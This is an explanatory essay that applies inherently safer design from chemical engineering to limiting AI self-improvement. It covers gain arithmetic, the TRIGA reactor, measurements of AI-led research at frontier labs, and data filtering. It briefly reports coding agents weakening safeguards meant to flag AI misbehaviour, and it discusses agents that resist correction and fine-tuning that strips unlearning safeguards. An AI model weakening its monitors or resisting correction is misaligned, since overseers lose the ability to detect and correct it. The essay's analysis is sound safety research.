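# Inherently safer design and the limiting of AI self-improvement

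## What are inherently safer design and AI self-improvement?

Inherently safer design is an approach to safety that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. Engineers first try to remove or reduce a hazard through a plant's basic design, and only then add alarms, relief valves and operating rules to control the hazard that remains. Recursive self-improvement is an idea from artificial intelligence (AI) research in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. The two subjects developed separately, but combining them raises the question of whether anyone could build an AI system whose construction limits how far it can improve itself or its successors, much as a plant with no chlorine on site cannot release chlorine.

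### Hazards and how engineers remove them

In June 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough, in England, exploded. The plant kept a large quantity of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure. A temporary pipe broke, and the escaping cloud caught fire, killing 28 people. Two years later a chemical release at Seveso, near Milan, sickened many people nearby. Many of today's safety techniques and regulations for such plants came from the attention these accidents drew, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia.

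In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture in Widnes titled "What you don't have, can't leak". He asked why plants stored such large amounts of flammable and toxic material, and whether they needed to run at such high temperatures and pressures. Engineers had usually taken the hazard as given and designed systems to contain it. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the hazard had to be there. He granted that some large stocks were unavoidable and that good design and operation could keep them under control, but he complained that designers had never consciously considered the size of the stock. He called plants designed this way "intrinsically safer". The word later became "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for their own equipment.

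Inherently safer design depends on distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is a property of a material, process or system that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine. Risk is the chance that the harm will occur. A better valve on a chlorine tank lowers the risk but not the hazard, because the tank still holds the same amount of equally poisonous chlorine. To reduce the hazard, an engineer has to change the material, the amount or the conditions. Sometimes this is impossible because the dangerous property is the one people buy the material for, as with petrol's flammability.

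The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body in the United States, sorts the ways of reducing a hazard into four strategies. Minimization means having less of the hazardous thing. For example, a plant can make a toxic intermediate in small amounts and use it immediately in the next reaction instead of storing tonnes of it. Substitution means replacing the hazardous thing with something less hazardous, such as using water instead of a flammable solvent. Moderation means keeping the hazardous thing in milder conditions, such as by diluting it or by refrigerating it so that a spill gives off less vapour. Simplification means removing complexity that makes errors likely or hard to see. For example, a reaction that yields no by-products needs no purification step, so the plant avoids the pumps, valves and possible mistakes that step would involve.

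Kletz and his co-author Paul Amyotte use the terms intensification and attenuation where CCPS uses minimize and moderate, and they remark that such categories overlap. Some entries on the CCPS list stretch the idea of inherently safer design. For example, siting a plant far from houses counts as moderation, although it doesn't change the chemicals inside.

Any hazard that remains calls for add-on safeguards, and process engineers rank all the options in four tiers: inherent, passive, active and procedural. For a tank of flammable solvent, the inherent solution is to replace the solvent with water. A dike around the tank is passive because its shape alone confines a spill, without any device having to work or anyone having to act. An active safeguard is a device that has to operate, such as a control system that cuts the flow before the tank overflows or a sprinkler that puts out the fire.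 The procedural safeguard is an operator trained to watch the level and close the feed. The National Research Council judged inherent and passive measures the most robust and reliable because they need the least monitoring. It also insisted that a real plant needs all four tiers, because no redesign removes every hazard.

Engineers disagree about where one tier ends and the next begins. Suppose a reaction can run away, heating itself faster and faster until the pressure bursts an ordinary vessel, and the designer specifies a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure the reaction can reach. Some engineers call this design inherently safer, while others call it passive because the runaway can still happen and the vessel only contains it. In a chemical plant, the label matters little as long as the vessel holds. It may matter more with AI, because a runaway process of self-improvement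 might be able to tamper with whatever contains it.

Three features of the inherent tier are precise enough to use as tests outside chemistry. CCPS requires the hazard reduction to be "permanent and inseparable". A water-based process meets this requirement because restoring the fire hazard would mean turning it into a different process, whereas an operator can switch off a sprinkler and leave the rest of the plant unchanged. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California have written an earlier, similar version of this definition into rules that require hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes.

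An inherently safer design also limits how bad the worst accident can be. If a site holds one tonne of a toxic gas, at most one tonne can escape, whatever combination of valves, alarms and people fails. If it holds fifty tonnes behind excellent safeguards, a large release may be very unlikely, but the worst case is still fifty tonnes. The National Research Council singled this out as an assurance that the other tiers do not give, since they make the worst case less likely but no smaller.

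Under a definition that CCPS wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010, a technology is inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology and with respect to a stated hazard. CCPS rejects the term "inherently safe" altogether. One process may carry less risk of acute poisoning than another but more risk of fire, so a claim that a design is inherently safer is meaningless unless it specifies both the alternative and the hazard.

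The best opportunity for inherently safer design comes early in the life of a process, before the company has chosen a technology, built the plant and promised customers a particular product. After that, each change costs more and involves more people.

### Recursive self-improvement and its three routes

The idea that machines might improve machines predates Kletz's lecture. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that people now apply this idea to something more modest, the growing capacity of AI systems to write code without human supervision.

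Companies disagree on what the term covers. Some apply it whenever AI feeds into the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the narrower definition. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and say that no such system exists yet. Under the broader definition, AI self-improvement is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

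The definition at the top of this section does not specify how much of the work humans do, so it treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. This is useful for studying limits, because a limit that took effect only when humans were no longer involved would come late.

A current AI system has two parts that can be improved, its weights and its scaffold. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a neural network behaves. Fine-tuning adjusts them through further training, usually on a small amount of data. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the network that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A system can improve itself in three ways: by editing its own scaffold, by producing data or training that changes its weights, or by doing the research that builds a successor.

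Scaffold editing is the quickest method. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, rewrites its instructions or writes itself a new tool, tests the new version on a set of tasks and keeps it if the score goes up. This needs no training run, but the weights don't change, so the same network still makes every decision. It is hard to tell how much of this the companies do from what they publish. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, which presumably includes software that surrounds Claude.

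Agents can reach such software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). According to that account, the edits did not make the agents more capable, but an agent with the access to weaken safeguards probably has much of the access it needs to make agents more capable.

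In self-training, a model writes practice problems with solutions, or grades other models' answers, and the developer trains it on the best results. The retrained model then produces the next batch. AI developers routinely train on text and grades from models, with people choosing the data and starting the run. This differs from a model that keeps updating itself. Anthropic's timeline of its own work gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude.

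Companies report most about successor research, in which an AI system does the work of a research staff. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), an essay from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes two cases. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models to propose algorithms, tests each one automatically and keeps the better ones for another round. The company has applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and the training of AI models. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training. The essay classes the public cases so far as partial or weak recursion. In full recursion, the system would find its own shortcoming, propose a remedy, carry it out, undergo an independent test and repeat the cycle with less human labour each time.

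Any limit on successor research will have to account for the fact that the system doing the research need not change. Locking its scaffold and freezing its weights leaves it as good a researcher as before, and the improvement appears in a different model.

### How much AI research AI systems do now

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* rebuts a viral post that mistook the share of code for a share of staff. The share of code is also a weak measure of research progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost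 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't measure how much faster a real training run would be, but the comparisons between models and with the researcher are still valid.

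In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

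The models do less well at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A judge model that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. That figure overstates the model's ability, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the human went wrong. In 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about a fifth of the time.

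Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it. Because Claude was both investigator and judge, the increase since February deserves more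 trust than the exact percentage.

OpenAI uses different measures and finds a similar pattern. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. People still intervened often, at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated,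 with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

OpenAI published its newest figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents over that period, and OpenAI warned, as EconoTimes noted, that the figures do not isolate a change in capability. The company also maintains that "humans are still central to AI development". Udinmwen (2026) quotes this in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, alongside the $23,000 a day that the company's heaviest users spend on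 agents at list prices.

All these figures measure who does the work, but not whether models improve faster as a result. The main outside attempt to find that out is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace and that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It also concluded, tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help,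 instead of 2 times.

Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3, against a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public. Outsiders cannot check the size of the acceleration, but none of this is a reason to think it is imaginary.

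*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

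In the engineers' sense, the hazard is an AI system's capacity to raise its own capability or a successor's, cycle after cycle. Any new design would have to be safer than present practice, in which companies give general-purpose models a growing part in that work and supervise them while they do it. A monitor that blocks an agent's edits to its scaffold is an active safeguard, and a rule that a person must approve every training run is a procedural one. If either is removed, the system can do everything it could do before the safeguard was added. An inherent limit would have to be inseparable from the system's basic nature, and it would have to bound the improvement that could follow if every monitor and rule failed at once. The remaining question is which limits on scaffold editing, self-training and successor research would count as inherent rather than added on.

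## Can self-improvement be made to slow down by itself?

Self-improvement could be inherently limited if the process died out without anyone stopping it. Whether it dies out or runs away depends on its gain, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces in the next cycle.

### The arithmetic of gain

If the gain is k and the first improvement counts as one unit, the next cycle adds k units, the one after that adds k², and so on. If k is below 1, the additions shrink and the total approaches 1/(1 − k). With a gain of 0.5, for example, the total approaches twice the first improvement and never exceeds it. If k is 1 or more, the total has no such limit and grows for as long as the cycles continue.

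| Gain (k) | Total after 20 cycles | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 57.3 | no limit |

The final total rises steeply as k nears 1. A designer who measured the gain at 0.95, with an error of 0.05 either way, would know only that the total lies between ten times the first step and infinity. The designer would also get little warning, since gains of 0.99 and exactly 1 produce similar totals after 20 cycles, although only the first process will ever level off. A limit that depends on keeping k just under 1 is fragile, because a slightly better tool for running experiments could raise k to 1 or more. A sturdier design would hold k far below 1 or make k fall as the system improves.

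The table assumes that k stays constant and that improvement comes in separate cycles. For continuous growth, researchers often use the equation

dA/dt = cA^p

where A is the level of capability, c sets the pace, and p describes how strongly the present level feeds its own growth. Let A start at 1 and c be 0.1 per year. If p is 0.5, A reaches 2.25 after ten years and 36 after a century, and its percentage growth keeps falling. If p is 1, growth is exponential: A reaches 2.7 after ten years and about 22,000 after a century. If p is 2, A doubles by year five, reaches 10 in year nine and becomes infinite at year ten. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so in that last case the equation must fail at some point, and something it leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, decides what happens next.

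A value of p below 1 is a weaker assurance than a gain that stays well below 1, because it slows the percentage growth of A but does not limit how large A can become.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a singularity as capability reaching infinity in a finite time. They prove that a singularity must happen if capability grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, and they give the latest date at which it can happen. If p is 1 or less and c stays bounded, it cannot happen. They also convert a data centre's power supply, cooling and bandwidth into ceilings on the rate of improvement. However, a fixed power supply alone isn't enough to rule out a singularity under their theorem, which also requires, roughly, that capability feeds back on its own growth no more than proportionally.

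Ruling out a singularity also leaves room for a lot of growth, since the 22,000-fold growth above doesn't count as one. The value of p depends on the scale used to measure capability. A benchmark score that rises by the same number of points every year has a p of 0, but the exponential of that score has a p of 1. Jafari and colleagues list the choice of measure as a limitation of their theory.

### Estimates of the gain in AI research

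*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. In its model, this depends on the product of three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise a model's capability, and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1.

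They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past data that the first quantity is about 1 and the second about 6.5. The third must then be at least 1/6.5, so each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

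The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, which puts the product at a little under 0.6. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and their labour is only one input to research, so the true average may be lower still. But this average covers a period that began with almost no help from AI, and the latest point may well have raised productivity more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

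*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold differently. Burtsev divides the research productivity that an improvement adds by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this ratio is above 1, small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. In his simplest model, more chips and researchers speed up progress without changing the ratio. A company can therefore advance quickly without amplifying its own gains, or cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

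Burtsev's model also covers companies that learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a gain of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Self-improvement would die out in either company alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1, so it would continue. A developer that built a reliable limit into its own system would not limit the industry, and might not limit itself if it kept adopting other companies' advances.

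### A reactor that limits itself

Nuclear engineers have built a device, the TRIGA, in which the gain falls as the process speeds up. It is a small research reactor made by the American company General Atomics, and the prototype started up in May 1958. In any reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split further nuclei. Engineers also use the letter k for the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before. The excess reactivity is roughly the amount by which k exceeds 1.

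Reactors are normally easy to control because a steady chain reaction depends on the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that emerge after a delay. If someone pulls a control rod out so far that the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, power multiplies within thousandths of a second, too fast for any operator to respond.

In a TRIGA reactor, the fuel itself counteracts a jump in power. Its rods contain uranium mixed with zirconium hydride, and the hydrogen slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. When the power jumps, the rods heat up at once. The hot hydrogen atoms vibrate harder and pass energy to the neutrons, so the neutrons move faster, split fewer nuclei and more often escape from the rod. This removes the excess reactivity, and the power falls sharply. There is almost no delay because the rods hold much of the hydrogen right beside the uranium.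 In many other reactors, the cooling water does most of the slowing, and heat takes time to reach it.

In a simple model named after Lothar Nordheim and Klaus Fuchs, the fuel's temperature rise is twice the excess reactivity divided by the reactivity the fuel loses per degree. The excess is measured from the point where immediate neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. The factor of two arises because the power peaks when heating has cancelled the excess, and the fuel then warms by as much again while the power falls. With an excess of 0.9% and a loss of 0.01% per degree, the fuel warms by 180 °C on average.

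Engineers tested this by provoking the surge. In *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor*, Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) suddenly added up to 1.6% of reactivity. Power peaked at 250 megawatts, and they detected no boiling in the core. According to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*, the prototype, first licensed to run at 10 kilowatts, later pulsed safely to over 1,000 megawatts. Instructors now repeat the experiment for students. In one demonstration described by the European Nuclear Society, compressed air shoots a rod out of the core and the power reaches 250 to 300 megawatts for about 40 milliseconds, releasing only about three kilowatt-hours of heat.

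*Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors* (Simnad, Foushee and West, 1976) records that the designers sought from the start a core that would end the surge before any damage, even if all the available excess reactivity were added at once. The temperature rise grows with the reactivity added, so the fuel's behaviour protects the core only if the operator hasn't loaded too much reactivity in the first place. The design therefore also relies on minimization.

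According to a training text hosted by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the effect "acts independently of any external controls". It doesn't need a sensor to detect the surge or a motor to drive a rod back in. The fuel that produces the power also ends the surge, so an operator could remove the effect only by replacing the fuel, which would make it a different reactor. In these small reactors, at least, the limit passes the CCPS test of being permanent and inseparable.

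An equivalent for AI would need some quantity that rises whenever a system improves itself and lowers the gain before the next cycle begins. That quantity would also have to come from whatever makes the system capable, so that removing the brake would remove the capability. Heat from the chips would not work, because an operator can add cooling and because the heat depends on how much computation the chips perform, not on how capable the model is.

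### Brakes that already exist

AI research already has some brakes that nobody designed, including a shortage of computing power. AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them would add little. But if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the shortage matters less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined which is true using data on four leading companies between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

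Experiments and training runs also take time, which limits how fast gains can compound. If the gain is 1.1 and each improvement takes six months to produce a better successor, a small advantage takes more than three and a half years to double, however many chips the company owns. The doubling time shrinks in proportion to the length of the cycle. An agent that edits its own scaffold needs no training run, so it may complete a cycle in hours.

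Diminishing returns are the third brake. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, better code can at most double its speed on that chip. Speeding up only part of a process also has a limited effect. If AI makes one of two equally long steps almost instantaneous, the whole job still takes about half as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI exhausts the easy gains in one part of the work and further gains then depend on progress in another.

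Harder problems don't necessarily mean slower progress, though. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that improvements can arrive faster and faster even as each one takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. AI systems are easy to copy, so this is a serious possibility. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), reviewed the possible bottlenecks and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

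METR's assessment of Anthropic from November 2026 is the best evidence on whether these brakes are working now. It found that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, with a central estimate of 1.9 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

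Mowshowitz warns that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but the pace of improvement could also double and then level off. Suppose people contribute one unit of improvement in every cycle and each unit produces another half unit in the next, a gain of 0.5. Improvement per cycle then levels off at two units, double the initial pace. With a gain of 1.1, it passes two units in the second cycle and keeps climbing. One observed doubling fits both cases. To tell them apart, METR would need to follow the pace across several more cycles, and outsiders would need to see more of the evidence, though METR notes that much of what Anthropic redacted was open to several plausible interpretations.

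Salvaggio doubts that better benchmark scores show models gaining all the abilities that research needs. Companies now train models heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and the benchmarks contain the same sort of task. He also argues that a closed loop of near-identical agents lacks variety and will converge on the same ideas.

His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This weakness fits the companies' own finding that people still do most of the high-level planning.

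But it would stop self-improvement only if the loop needs those missing abilities. Much of AI research consists of making training cheaper or code faster, and a computer can check both. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this case, a narrow skill at improving algorithms can be enough to sustain acceleration in algorithms, even while broader abilities lag. Salvaggio's argument gives more reason to expect uneven progress than a halt.

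Even if the brakes on self-improvement are strong today, they come from circumstances rather than design. A company can buy more chips, shorten its experiments or find a new approach with more room for improvement. Better models also ease the shortage of computing, because they bring in revenue and investment that pay for more of it. In a TRIGA reactor, by contrast, a larger surge in power produces more heat, which slows the reaction more strongly.

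### An architecture that makes self-change costly

*The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Trevor Buteau, proposes a way for an AI system to slow its own self-improvement. It starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a model of how the world produces what it observes. The agent chooses actions that keep two quantities low: the gap between what it expects to observe and what it prefers to observe, and its uncertainty about what it will observe.

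Buteau treats self-modification as an action that the agent must evaluate like any other. To do so, the agent has to predict how the world would look to its modified self. An exact prediction would require running the successor's entire computation inside its own, which it lacks the resources to do, so it extrapolates from its present model and remains partly uncertain. He proves that for small changes this uncertainty is at least Cd², where d measures how much the change alters the agent's perception and C is a positive constant, so doubling d quadruples this lower bound.

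An agent needs even more resources to consider a whole series of changes, because it must foresee every successor from its original model. If ten equal steps all lead in the same direction, the tenth successor is ten times as far from the original as the first and takes at least a hundred times as many resources to foresee. The minimum resources for all ten add up to 385 times the minimum for the first. This limit gets stronger as the process advances, as it does in a TRIGA reactor.

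The proof rests on four assumptions. The agent must judge changes to itself by the same standard as any other action. It must lack the computing power to simulate its successor exactly. A change to its model must produce a corresponding change in its behaviour, and the parts that change must affect something it observes. The second assumption looks weak for AI development, because a company can train a successor, run it in isolation and see what it does. An agent with the same facilities could remove much of its uncertainty by experiment.

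The compounding also applies only when the original agent evaluates the entire series in advance. If each successor considers only the next small step, the guaranteed penalty for ten steps is 10 times that of the first, instead of 385 times. Dividing the same total change into a hundred smaller steps reduces the penalty by another factor of ten. Buteau accepts that the design favours gradual change, and suggests that outside safety measures would then have time to detect any drift. But the design would then rely partly on a monitor, which is an add-on safeguard.

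The brake is strongest on changes to what the agent perceives and wants, and weakest on changes to its understanding of how the world works. A better understanding of the world is a large part of what makes a system more capable, so the brake does not fall mainly on capability. Buteau regards this as an advantage, because growth would be easiest where he thinks it is safest. For anyone who wants to limit self-improvement as such, it is a gap. Successor research may be another gap, because an agent that builds a separate system need not change its own perception.

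The protection for the agent's preferences also fails for what Buteau calls a desperate agent, one whose own model predicts that it will not get what it prefers. Such an agent may expect a radical change to help. In his simulations, desperation weakened the brake by a factor of 100 to 400. He argues that an agent which shares its users' goals should take bold steps in a shared crisis. But an agent with a poor model of the world can look desperate for no good reason. The protection is also just as strong for an agent that starts with the wrong goals, so that agent will resist correction.

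Buteau tested the mathematics on toy agents with between 28 and 1,738 parameters. The minimum cost rose almost exactly with the square of the perceptual change, as his theorem predicts. The simulations measured the cost of changes but didn't test whether an agent would avoid high-cost ones. He says that current deep learning lacks the properties his proof requires, so the result doesn't apply to the models that companies now use for research. A test equivalent to the TRIGA pulse would give a capable agent with those properties every opportunity to change itself and measure how far it goes. Buteau leaves even a small version of this test, in which a toy agent chooses among ready-made successors, to future work.

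## Can minimization leave an AI too little to improve itself with?

Self-improvement uses up or relies on certain materials, as a chemical process does, and minimization would mean giving an AI system less of them. The main difficulty is that many of the abilities people want from an AI system are also the ones it would use to improve itself, just as the flammability that makes petrol dangerous also makes it useful.

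Anthropic's work on new chips is an example. Before a model can run on an unfamiliar chip, someone has to write kernels for it, the low-level programs that carry out the network's arithmetic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown telling investors that supporting a new chip once took dozens of engineers months. Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. The same skill lets Anthropic serve more customers and train a successor on more chips, so nobody could remove the second use without losing the first.

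### What self-improvement draws on

An engineer's inventory for self-improvement would have at least five entries.

| What the system has | What having less would mean | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of machine learning | Training the model without papers, textbooks or code about building AI models | Help for AI researchers, students and companies that train their own models |
| General coding skill | A model that programs badly or not at all | Most software work |
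| Access to its own weights and training code | Running agents where they cannot read or change either | Debugging training runs and making the model run faster |
| Compute | Fewer operations for training, experiments and running agents | Better models, more users and research of every kind |
| Memory between tasks | Starting each task without notes from earlier ones | Long projects, and assistants that learn a user's preferences |

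These losses differ greatly in size. Few customers would want a general-purpose model that cannot program, so removing coding skill would in effect make the model a specialised system. Far fewer people need a model that knows machine learning. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to weaken Claude's help with building frontier language models, and it estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage that Willison reproduces. Anthropic would lose much more than its customers, because AI at least collaborates in over 90% of the company's research. Anthropic therefore has the strongest reason to keep machine learning in the model, and it also decides what the model learns.

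A customer's coding agent has no use for its model's weights or training code, so the public would lose little if both were kept out of the agent's reach. But this would not reduce the stock of either. The chips that run a model have to hold its weights, so the company can only put a barrier around the weights. Research on a successor model can also start from any training code, including code that other people have published.

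Memory is just as hard to take away. An agent that can save a file can leave notes for the next agent. If a company merges an agent's improvement into its codebase, the improvement stays there even if no agent remembers making it.

### How separable is skill at AI research?

Removing knowledge of machine learning would help only if a model could lack it and still program well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence about how closely such abilities go together. It assigns each of 179 models a single capability number and uses that number to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the number accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores, which means a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

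The exceptions show that developers can make a model stronger in some subjects than in others. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second, smaller pattern of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. So a model's coding ability can be somewhat stronger than its mathematical ability. But the companies that built these models all wanted broad ability, so the correlations provide little evidence about what would happen if a company deliberately left a subject out.

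To limit self-improvement through minimization, a developer would have to separate some coding knowledge from the rest. Making a training program faster requires knowledge of processors, memory and parallel computing, and so does making a weather simulation faster. AI research also draws on more distinctive knowledge, such as which network designs and training methods work, and why. That knowledge is written down mostly in documents about machine learning, which a developer could try to leave out of the training data.

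### Leaving knowledge out of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if documents about it are kept out of that collection. They chose areas of biology related to biological weapons and measured the models' knowledge with harmless exam questions.

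They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8.4% of all documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used a small neural network to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed about 5%. The filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

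The filtered models did no better than chance when the test scored each answer separately, so that they could not compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge that a model already has, holds up much less well than filtering. Citing nine earlier studies, O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undid such safeguards within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer. In their own tests, one leading method soon stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the forbidden subject. The likely reason is that unlearning mostly suppresses the use of knowledge and leaves it in the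 weights. In the engineers' terms, unlearning controls a hazard that filtering aims to avoid.

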